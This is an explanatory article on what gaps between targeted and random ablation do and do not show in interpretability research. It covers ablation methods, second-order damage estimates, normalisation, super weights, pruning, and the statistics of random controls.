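# What targeted versus random ablation gaps do and do not prove about mechanisms

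## What does the gap between targeted and random ablation measure?

An ablation experiment removes part of a neural network and measures how much worse the network performs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these experiments to test ideas about which parts do what. Because removing arbitrary parts can also hurt performance, they usually compare removing the parts they suspect with removing the same number of parts at random. If removing the suspected parts hurts performance far more, this supports only part of the conclusion that those parts carry out the computation under study, and how much it supports depends on details of the experiment that are easy to overlook.

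### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to that vector, one layer at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries, or dimensions, in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At any depth it is just the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum as

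$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the two terms in brackets are what layer $k$ contributes.

$\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head takes information from the residual stream at one token, transforms it and adds the result to the stream at another token. This lets earlier words influence the prediction of the next one. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

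$\mathrm{MLP}_k$ comes from a multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to it, which gives a single number called the neuron's activation. For each neuron, the block then adds to the stream a vector proportional to its activation.

Before a layer uses the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues omit this step from their equations because, up to a variable scaling factor, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. That factor depends on the whole vector, so an ablation that removes a large part of the vector also changes the scale of everything else that later layers receive.

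### Ways of removing a component

Here, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can remove: a weight, a neuron, a dimension, an attention head, an MLP block or a whole layer. To remove a component, the researcher replaces its output with another value, because the later layers still need an input there. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, require this substitute to be statistically independent of the network's current input, so that it carries no information about that input. Three common substitutes are zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over many inputs (mean ablation), and its output on another input drawn at random (resample ablation).

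Suppose a neuron's activations on four inputs are 9, 10, 10 and 11, and the model is processing the input that gives 11. Zero ablation changes the activation by 11. Mean ablation replaces it with 10, a change of 1, and resample ablation might replace it with 9, a change of 2. All three remove the information that the activation was slightly higher than usual on this input. Zero ablation also removes the roughly 10 that the neuron supplies on every input, which later layers had available throughout training. Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it, and not necessarily a neutral one.

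Li and Janson distinguish two ways a substitute value can do harm. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried. Spoofing is harm caused by the substitute itself, either because the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or because the new value conflicts with information from other components and pushes later activations into a state that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation, and they prove that no input-independent substitute can do less damage. Any damage another method does beyond that minimum is spoofing.

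The substitute value can add a lot of damage. Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 small with a task in which the model has to name the recipient of an object. If Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives away an apple, for example, the model should name John. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On this task, about 89% of the damage from zero-ablating a typical head or MLP block therefore came from the substitute value rather than the lost information.

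Another method, counterfactual ablation, replaces a component's value with the value it takes on a deliberately altered version of the same input. Li and Janson's strict definition of ablation excludes it because the replacement still depends on the input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with zero and mean ablation on neurons of the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy the most, as expected, since its values steer the model towards a wrong answer. Under all three methods, a domain's own neurons mattered more to that domain than other domains' neurons did. Changing the ablation method can therefore change the size of a difference without changing its direction.

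Where the substitution happens also matters. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them, so a single head has to be zeroed before that multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that did the zeroing afterward and so removed an arbitrary slice of the mixed output of all the heads.

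### Damage and the ablation gap

Let $L$ be a model's average loss on some body of text, and $L_S$ its loss after the ablation of a set of components $S$. The damage is

$$D(S) = L_S - L$$

For language models, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over tokens and measured in nats. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to that loss.

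The ablation gap compares the damage from the targeted set with the average damage from $n$ random sets $R_1, \dots, R_n$ of the same size:

$$G(S) = D(S) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(R_i)$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 nats on French text. A researcher suspects that 20 particular neurons handle French and sets them to zero. The loss rises to 3.50, so the damage $D(S)$ is 0.50 nats. Zeroing each of five random sets of 20 neurons instead gives losses of 3.01, 3.03, 3.02, 3.00 and 3.04. The average random damage is 0.02 nats, so the gap is 0.48. Zeroing the suspected neurons raises perplexity from 20.1 to 33.1, while zeroing a random set raises it to about 20.5 on average.

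*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for accuracy, as the mean score after random ablations minus the score after the targeted one. The intact model's score cancels out because both damages are measured from it. The paper studies attention heads that link a question to the relevant place in a long video, and tests whether models can recall a six-digit number read aloud in the video. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zeroing the 5% of all heads that scored highest for making this link reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 0. Zeroing randomly chosen other heads, with the same number in each layer, left it at 96.9%. The damages are 98.3 and 1.4 percentage points, so the gap is 96.9. This random set is a matched control, meaning that it resembles the targeted set in some respect besides size, here the layers its heads come from.

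Results this stark explain the method's appeal. It has the form of a controlled experiment, and the control, random ablation, often has almost no effect. The method also suits many kinds of components. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, notes that an advantage of studying neurons directly is that researchers can then remove them to test what they do. For circuits, small subsets of components and connections said to be responsible for a behaviour, Barez and colleagues recommend random sets of the same size as a standard baseline.

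*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) extends the comparison to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations using only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Removing 9 features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Accuracy averaged 93.6% when the features removed were instead one of 20 control sets with similar activation frequency and strength.

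Researchers tend to claim more than such gaps show. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), masking 87 targeted heads in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy at finding a planted fact in a long text from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads changed nothing. The paper presents this as its strongest causal evidence and as a "double dissociation". That term comes from neuropsychology, where it requires two lesions that each impair a different task, but the OLMo-2 comparison involves only one task.

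### From a gap to a mechanism

Suppose the gap of 0.48 nats in the French example appears again on new text and with new random sets. New text is important because researchers normally pick the set that scores highest on some data, and part of its lead on those data may be luck. A gap that replicates shows that this intervention on these components changes this output more than the same intervention on typical components does. This causal finding is narrow, because the gap could differ with another substitute value or another kind of text. Random sets also consist mostly of ordinary neurons, and the 20 suspected neurons may be unusual in a way that has nothing to do with French.

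The targeted neurons can differ from random ones in the size of their activations. If the 20 targeted neurons have activations a hundred times larger than most, setting them to zero moves the residual stream much further than zeroing 20 ordinary neurons would, and the loss could rise for that reason alone. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the damage comes from losing the information in the neurons' values.

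A stronger claim is that the effect is specific to a task. An experiment on French text alone cannot establish this, because even neurons whose content matters might matter equally for French, English and computer code. An even stronger claim is that the neurons compute a named quantity, such as the grammatical gender of a noun, which the rest of the model then uses. Removing the neurons is a poor test of this claim because it only shows that the model performs worse without them. The natural test is an interchange intervention, which gives the neurons the values they take on another input and checks whether the output changes as it should if they compute that quantity.

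Huang arranges claims of this kind on a ladder with five rungs: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The following example gives a possible claim at each rung for heads suspected of copying a repeated word.

| Rung | What one would claim about the heads |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Their activity rises when a word is about to repeat |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can predict the repeated word from their outputs |
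| Intervention effect | Ablating them makes copying worse, by more than matched controls do |
| Specific causal contribution | Ablating them harms copying more than it harms other tasks |
| Mechanistic role | They perform an identified step of the copying computation |

In one result of this kind, Huang found damage of 0.412 nats from ablating the targeted heads, against 0.029 for random heads. Huang places it on the third rung because the evidence that the heads served copying in particular did not hold up in a larger run. The ladder has no separate rung for the question of size, which falls between the third and the fourth. The rung names are also not standard. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* concludes that its features make a "specific causal contribution" too, but by this it means that they outdid similarly active features on the same task. On Huang's ladder that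 is still an intervention effect, though a well-controlled one.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives a similar ordering: information that is present in a model, information that is attributed to certain components, information whose disturbance changes the output, and information that the model causally uses. One of its experiments shows how large the gap between the last two can be. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint naming a wrong option, and then explained their answers. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the hint very well, and intervening on it had more effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. However, a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which hint the model had seen, and the random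 control alone would not have revealed this.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from associations to interventions to counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened in a particular case). Ablation is an intervention, so it supports the claim that ablating a circuit changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but not the claim that this is *the* circuit for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues count a circuit as necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues are stricter, treating necessity as a counterfactual claim, which an average drop in accuracy does not establish.

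Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers make stronger causal claims than their methods support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% of the claims they could score were worded in a way that allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Language models annotated the claims and agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. Joshi and colleagues interpret the figure as a sign of unsettled vocabulary and warn against taking it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

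In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers that they had picked and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claim would follow from its measurements. For ablation, one such assumption is that the intervention removes all of the relevant content and changes nothing else. An ablation gap alone does not test this assumption.

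## Why does removing large components tend to do more damage, whatever they do?

The extra damage from removing a large component rather than a small one depends on how the loss responds to changes in the trained network. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) estimated this response for single parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to find which ones could be deleted from a network that read handwritten digits.

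### A second-order estimate of the damage

Let $E$ be the loss, and suppose each parameter $u_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta u_i$. The loss then changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss as $u_i$ changes, and $h_{ii}$ is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. The terms $h_{ij}$ describe interactions, in which changing one parameter alters the effect of changing another. The dots stand for cubic and higher terms.

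Le Cun and colleagues simplified this in three ways. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where every slope is zero, so the first sum disappears. They also ignored the interactions and the higher terms. Deleting a parameter $u$ changes it by $-u$, so the estimated damage from deleting it is

$$D(u) \approx \frac{1}{2} h u^2$$

With a curvature of 2, deleting a parameter of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01, and deleting one of size 0.2 raises it by 0.04. At equal curvature, damage grows with the square of the parameter's size. The parameter's role in the network affects the estimate only through $h$, which measures how sharply the loss responds, whatever the reason. The estimate therefore predicts a positive ablation gap when a researcher compares deleting the largest parameters with deleting random ones, unless the large parameters have much lower curvature.

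The estimate worked well for small deletions. The digit network had 2,578 parameters, and the predicted rise in loss matched the actual rise until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 of them, starting with those estimated to do the least damage. The two then diverged, partly because the interactions add up and the higher-order terms matter more for larger parameters. The formula is therefore least accurate for experiments that remove a network's largest components. It gives a reason to expect more damage from removing them but can't reliably predict how much.

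The slope term can also matter. It vanishes only at a minimum, and only for the loss that training minimised, averaged over the training data. Large language models usually stop training before they reach a minimum, and ablation studies often measure the loss on one task or one kind of text. The estimate is then

$$D(u) \approx -g u + \frac{1}{2} h u^2$$

If the earlier parameter of size 0.1 and curvature 2 has a slope of 0.3, deleting it changes the loss by −0.03 + 0.01 = −0.02, which is an improvement. If the slope is −0.3, deleting it raises the loss by 0.04. The slope term outweighs the curvature term whenever $|g|$ is greater than $h|u|/2$, which is 0.1 in this example. The slope term also grows with the parameter's size, but only linearly.

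Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, use the slope term $-gu$ alone to measure importance. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, roughly one weight in two million, reduced performance to near zero on most of the four benchmarks of coding, mathematics and common sense. Zeroing the same number of weights with the most extreme values, or the most extreme slopes, degraded performance more slowly.

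Deleting weights from either end of the ranking caused the collapse. At the lower end the score is strongly negative, so the slope term predicts that deletion would improve the loss. Weights with large scores of either sign were therefore fragile, and the negative sign was misleading, as one might expect when the change is too large for a straight-line estimate.

### Large weights and large inputs

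The same reasoning covers whole neurons, because zeroing a neuron on every input has the same effect as zeroing all of its outgoing weights. It also shows why large activations matter as well as large weights. Consider a weight $w$ that carries an input $x$ into a neuron. Le Cun and colleagues show that its curvature is $h = c x^2$, where $c$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the neuron's weighted sum. Substituting this into the estimate gives

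$$D(w) \approx \frac{1}{2}\, c\,(w x)^2$$

averaged over inputs. The size that counts is therefore the size of the product $wx$, which is what the weight actually contributes to the neuron.

Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller or reduce the compute it needs, has relied heavily on the simpler idea that small weights matter least. *Magnitude pruning* deletes the weights closest to zero. This follows from the estimate if all weights have the same curvature, because ranking them by $\frac{1}{2}hu^2$ then gives the same order as ranking them by size.

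Le Cun and colleagues tested this shortcut on their digit network. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss much more than deleting the weights with the least estimated damage first. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph, so size was an imperfect guide to damage but far better than chance. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a successor method that includes interactions between weights, also warns that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights, because a low error can depend on small ones.

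In large language models the assumption of equal curvature fails badly, because some inputs are around a hundred times larger than others. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a correction called Wanda. It scores the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm of input $j$ over a sample of text, a measure of its overall size. Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.1 and 0.5, with typical inputs of 100 and 1. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight and change the neuron's sum by 10. Wanda would delete the second and change it by only 0.5.

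Wanda ranks weights only against others that feed the same neuron. Those weights share the same $c$, so they can be ranked by the size of $wx$ alone. Sun and colleagues describe the method as a local version of Optimal Brain Damage that is meant to preserve each neuron's output instead of the loss of the whole network.

The correction makes a large difference. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, but only to 7.26 with Wanda. Sun and colleagues also tried magnitude pruning that compared only weights that share an input, so that the size of the input cancels out. Perplexity then rose only to 8.86, which suggests that differences in input size caused most of the extra damage. Wanda's score still leaves out the slope term, which *Wanda++* (2025) adds back because earlier work had found that slopes improve the ranking.

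### How normalisation adds to the damage

Large entries in the residual stream can also do damage through the normalisation step that precedes each block. Many current models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}$$

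The model then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which does not affect the argument.

A vector at one token might have 4,096 entries, of which two are 2,622 and 1,547 and the rest are 0.2. The two large values come from measurements of massive activations, which are rare and extremely large values in the hidden states of language models. Their squares add up to about 9.27 million, while the squares of the other 4,094 entries add up to about 164. The root mean square is therefore about 47.6, and the model divides by it, which reduces each ordinary entry from 0.2 to about 0.004.

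Setting the two large entries to zero lowers the root mean square to 0.2, so each ordinary entry becomes 1 after normalisation, about 238 times its previous value. Every neuron in the next block then receives about 238 times the usual contribution from each ordinary entry, but its weights were trained on inputs of a very different size. Zeroing two ordinary entries instead changes the root mean square by less than one part in a hundred million.

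| Entries set to zero | Root mean square | Ordinary entries grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 1 |
| Two ordinary entries | 47.6 | 1.00 |
| The 1,547 only | 41.0 | 1.16 |
| The 2,622 only | 24.2 | 1.97 |
| Both large entries | 0.2 | 238 |

An experiment that compared removing the two large entries with removing random pairs could therefore find an enormous gap even if the large entries had the same values on every input and carried no information about the text. The example also shows that the assumption of no interactions can fail badly. Removing either large entry alone at most doubles the ordinary entries, but removing both multiplies them by 238, so ablating large entries one at a time would miss most of the effect.

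A researcher can separate the two sources of damage by zeroing the large entries while holding the root mean square at its original value. Any remaining damage comes from the loss of the entries themselves. Mean ablation also keeps the overall size of the vector almost unchanged if the large entries hardly vary.

### When large weights are harmless

Size does not always predict damage. A *super weight* is a single parameter whose removal multiplies a language model's perplexity many times. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed them in five models, using coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights out of more than a billion raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951, a factor of 3,663. Accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing. In Mistral-7B,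 removing one weight made perplexity infinite.

Subramanian and colleagues had no published super weight coordinates for five other models, so in each they zeroed two of the largest weights in the matrices where super weights usually occur, which write the output of an MLP block to the residual stream. Perplexity stayed the same to two decimal places in four of the models and fell from 24.08 to 24.04 in Gemma-2-9B. The largest weights in one of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

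The results of Subramanian and colleagues support their conclusion that large magnitude alone does not identify a super weight. They also suggest that not all language models have super weights, but the evidence for this is weaker. They tested no model with both methods, so the second group may have super weights that ranking by magnitude failed to find. One of the models that the removals did not harm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a later member of the same family as Llama-3-8B, where removing three published weights was catastrophic.

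The published coordinates come from a search for weights that produce activation spikes. A spike depends on the weight's input as well as the weight, so the search selects for a large $wx$, while the ranking selected for a large $w$. The super weights therefore fit the idea that size drives damage, if size means the size of the weight's contribution. They also seem to be a fixed feature of the model. In OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

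Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared several measures of the importance of neuron rows on a larger scale. A row is the set of weights that produces one output of a matrix. For each measure, they ranked all the rows in a model, zeroed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked share, and recorded perplexity without retraining. Two of the measures are attribution scores, which trace the model's prediction back through the network to estimate how much each row contributed. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this by passing credit backward layer by layer. Integrated gradients averages the slope over 16 steps from zero to the actual value, so it depends less on the slope at a single point.

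The results for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has a perplexity of 13.3 when intact, show the contrast:

| Measure used to rank rows | Perplexity without the lowest 5% | Perplexity without the highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 419 | 882 |
| Average weight size | 12,700 | 19,600 |
| Average activation size | 495 | 164,000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 18.2 | 259,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.2 | 290,000 |

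The right-hand column supports the main expectation. Eswar and colleagues picked the rows with the largest activations without knowing what those rows do, and zeroing them raised the loss by about five nats more than zeroing random rows did. Zeroing the rows with the largest weights also did more damage than zeroing random ones.

Weight size is nevertheless a poor guide, because the left-hand column shows that zeroing the rows with the *smallest* weights was also far worse than zeroing random rows. This is likely because the ranking compares rows across the whole model. Some layers and matrices may use smaller weights than others, in which case a low rank reflects a row's location more than its importance.

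Removing rows did little damage only when they were chosen by attribution scores. This method still did less damage than the others in all five models when Eswar and colleagues zeroed 30% of the rows. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity was about 762,000 after zeroing random rows, 1.05 million after zeroing the rows with the smallest weights, and 98 after zeroing the rows ranked lowest by integrated gradients. The first two figures are both worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens, so the difference between them means little.

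### Dispensable parts and random masks

These scores were designed to find parts that a network can do without, not to identify what a part computes. A head may carry out a step of a task and still be dispensable because another head does the same thing. In the normalisation example, by contrast, the two large entries are indispensable even if they contribute nothing specific to the task. Pruning studies also usually let the remaining weights adjust after the removal, while ablation studies do not.

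A method for choosing which weights to remove can succeed without revealing which individual weights matter. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) examined methods that remove weights before training and then train the rest. When the researchers shuffled which weights were removed within each layer, keeping the number the same, accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods had found useful proportions of weights to remove from each layer, but their choices of individual weights added nothing.

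Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, reached the same result independently. The methods they tested did just as well when they chose which weights to remove using images with scrambled pixels and random labels. Su and colleagues also removed weights at random, using a simple formula for how many to keep in each layer. With 90% of the weights gone, an image classifier reached 93.77% accuracy, compared with 93.01% to 93.66% for three published methods. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer a partial explanation: the shuffling hardly changed the distribution of the remaining weight values in each layer.

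This result does not hold for every pruning method. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling did lower accuracy when magnitude pruning chose the weights after training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) introduces a method that passes the shuffling check even though it chooses weights very early in training. The method searches for a whole set of weights at once, because scoring weights separately ignores their interactions. With 1.44% of an image classifier's weights remaining, it reached 80.26% accuracy, compared with 62.59% to 70.18% for three older scoring methods that fail the check.

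In large language models, the choice of which weights to remove can greatly affect the initial damage but matter little once the remaining weights are adjusted. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, removed half the weights of Qwen-2.5-72B. Perplexity was 226.30 with magnitude pruning and 5.99 with Wanda. They then adjusted the remaining weights, one transformer block at a time, to reproduce the original activations on 256 samples of text. Perplexity fell to 5.93 with magnitude pruning and 5.86 with Wanda. That is too little text to reteach the model much about language, so most of the damage from magnitude pruning was probably a disruption that the remaining weights could correct. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, a clear difference remained after the adjustment, with a perplexity of 31.35 for magnitude pruning and 20.48 for Wanda.

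Studies of larger components have found similar results. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that removing a random quarter of a model's layers was competitive with choosing them carefully, once further training had repaired the model. When half the layers were removed, random removal scored 20.5% and the best method scored 42.2%, on a scale where 0 is guessing. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a model whose perplexity on one text collection was 36,761.5 immediately after pruning. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it matched models pruned by the same amount with other methods. That much retraining could have taught the model new abilities to replace lost ones, as well as corrected a disruption, so this case shows only that the initial damage was a poor guide to the final result.

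Eswar and colleagues ran a version of the shuffling check on LLaMA-3.1-8B without retraining, which makes it closer to an ablation study. They removed as many rows from each layer as each attribution score had selected, but picked the rows within the layer at random. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the random choice gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from the score's choice. For integrated gradients, it gave 1,301, much worse than the score's 98. Much of the advantage of layer-wise relevance propagation over fully random removal therefore came from how it spread the removals across layers, while integrated gradients also identified individual rows that could be removed with less damage. They do not claim that the rows a score ranks highest make up a mechanism, because many different sets of rows can produce the same effect.

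## How strong a control is a random set?

Random sets show how much damage to expect from removing typical components. If most components do little and a few do a great deal, nearly every small random set consists of components that do little, so almost any deliberately chosen set can cause more damage.

### When a few components carry most of the importance

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. Suppose that two of them are critical and the other 766 hardly matter. The probability that a random pair includes at least one critical dimension is

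$$1 - \frac{766}{768}\cdot\frac{765}{767} \approx 0.0052$$

or about 0.5%. A researcher who draws 20 random pairs has a 90% chance of missing both critical dimensions every time.

Suppose also that removing a critical dimension raises the loss by 2 nats, that removing any other raises it by 0.001, and that these increases add up. Removing the critical pair then raises the loss by 4 nats and removing a typical random pair raises it by 0.002, a ratio of 2,000. If one of the 20 random pairs includes a critical dimension, the average increase for random pairs rises to about 0.10 nats and the ratio falls to about 40. The gap only falls from about 4.0 to 3.9 nats, so it is a steadier measure than the ratio, which many papers report.

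Real networks can be this uneven. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) masked at most about 15 neurons per model, one after another in order of importance, and perplexity jumped suddenly along the way.

When importance is so concentrated, any selection rule that tends to pick critical components will beat random sets, even if it picks them for a reason unrelated to the researcher's hypothesis. Suppose a researcher looks for dimensions that handle French by ranking them by the difference between their average values on French and English text. A dimension that averages 51 on French and 50 on English would rank above one that averages 0.8 on French and 0.2 on English, even though the second dimension's average is four times as high on French. Removing the first dimension would probably do great damage in any language because its values are so large. Comparison with random dimensions would then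 seem to confirm that the researcher had found dimensions for French.

Some selection rules come close to estimating ablation damage directly. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) ranks neurons by a score that combines the size of their activations with the slope of the loss, then compares the top neurons with random ones, citing the neuroscience practice of comparing targeted and random lesions. The score closely resembles the slope-based estimate of ablation damage, so a large gap mainly confirms that the estimate works.

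### A random control that depended on one draw

Larger random sets do include critical components, and the average effect can then depend on a single draw. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B. Six of the model's 24 layers use standard attention, and the other 18 use linear attention, whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The study removed all the layers of one type, then each of five random sets of the same size.

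| Layers removed | Perplexity, targeted set | Average perplexity, random sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 6 (standard attention) | 625 | 41,154 |
| 18 (linear attention) | 268,337 | 1,748,920 |

Random removal did more damage in both cases, so the ablation gaps are negative. But the six-layer result comes almost entirely from one of the five random sets, which included the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, less than the 625 from removing the standard attention layers. A random set of six layers includes the first layer a quarter of the time, so all five sets would miss it in 24% of repetitions, and those repetitions would probably give a gap of the opposite sign.

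Averaging perplexities also gives too much weight to the worst draw. The loss was 6.44 nats after targeted removal and averaged at most 7.13 nats after random removal, so averaging losses gives a perplexity ratio of about 2 instead of 66. Borobia and colleagues urge caution about the six-layer result because of its variance.

The first layer uses linear attention, so it could not have been in the targeted set of standard attention layers. It also makes an unusually large change to the residual stream, 1.98 times as large as the vector it receives, while the average for the other layers is about 0.5. Across the model's layers, the relative size of this change correlated with the accuracy lost by removing the layer (r = 0.55). A control that excluded the first layer would have been a better match for the attention layers, and compared with that control, removing attention layers did more damage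 than removing random ones.

Accuracy did not show this difference. Averaged over five benchmarks, it fell from 0.476 to 0.210 after removal of the six attention layers and to 0.206 after random removal. Both scores are close to guessing, so they had little room to differ.

### Choosing components by their effect

Circular selection means choosing components because they had a large measured effect and then reporting that same measurement as evidence of their importance. The reported effect is too large because components whose measurements were high by luck are more likely to be chosen.

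Suppose a model has 144 attention heads, none of which affects a task, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five heads with the largest measured effects will show about 0.11 nats of damage on average, while random sets of heads will average about zero. Drawing more random sets doesn't help, because the error is in the targeted measurement. Researchers can correct this by choosing the heads on one set of examples and measuring their effect on a held-out set, where these five heads would average about zero.

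McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding a fixed direction to its residual stream while it answered questions. In 3.8% of responses, the model explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and improved its answer. They identified 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with this recovery, and removing them reduced the rate by 27%, to 2.8%. They had found the features with the same 38 prompts, so they repeated the test on 20 new ones. Removing the features reduced the rate there by 30 to 45%, from 5.0%, so luck in the choice of features does not explain the effect.

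Held-out data corrects only for luck in the selection. If a component is critical to everything the model does, ablating it will do great damage on both the selection examples and the held-out examples, so choosing components by their effect will find it.

### How many random sets are enough?

A permutation test compares the targeted set with each random set individually. If a researcher draws $B$ random sets and $k$ of them do at least as much damage as the targeted set, the p-value is

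$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

This p-value estimates how often a random set would do at least as much damage as the targeted set. The added 1s count the targeted set itself, which is another random set under the hypothesis being tested. Without them, the p-value would be zero whenever no random set did as much damage. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that drawing only some of the possible sets cannot justify a p-value of zero. It found that published p-values in genomics were typically too low by about $1/B$ because researchers had omitted the added 1s.

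With $B$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.17 for 5 sets, 0.05 for 19 and 0.001 for 1,000. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tested 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M, identified by matching neurons between that model and GPT-2. Zeroing them raised perplexity far more than zeroing any of five random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer, but the p-value for that result is still only 0.17. A stronger claim requires an assumption about how damage from random sets is distributed, such as that no rare set does vastly more damage than the five drawn.

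The limit matters more when a study tests many targeted sets, because each set needs a smaller p-value to count as significant. *permApprox* (2026) avoids the limit by fitting a smooth curve to the largest values drawn and extrapolating. Extrapolating is risky for ablation because the rare sets that include a critical component may do far more damage than a curve fitted to the other sets would predict.

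Many studies use a single random set. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeats one such experiment with eight more random sets on several models. In OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.40 percentage points, and the original set was at the median. In Pythia 1B, the result depended mainly on which heads were drawn. The paper considers one random set adequate when its effect is small. But a single draw is also most likely to be harmless when a few components are critical, as in the example with 768 dimensions.

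Even with thousands of random draws, a small p-value shows only that ablating the targeted set is unusually damaging. In that example, a rule that selected just one of the two critical dimensions would have a p-value of about 0.005, regardless of how it selected that dimension.

### Five attention heads for copying a word

Huang combined held-out data with 1,000 draws for each control. GPT-2 small read four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. On 100 examples, Huang measured how much zeroing each of the model's 144 heads lowered the log probability of the correct word. Huang then took the five heads with the largest effects and tested them on another 100 examples.

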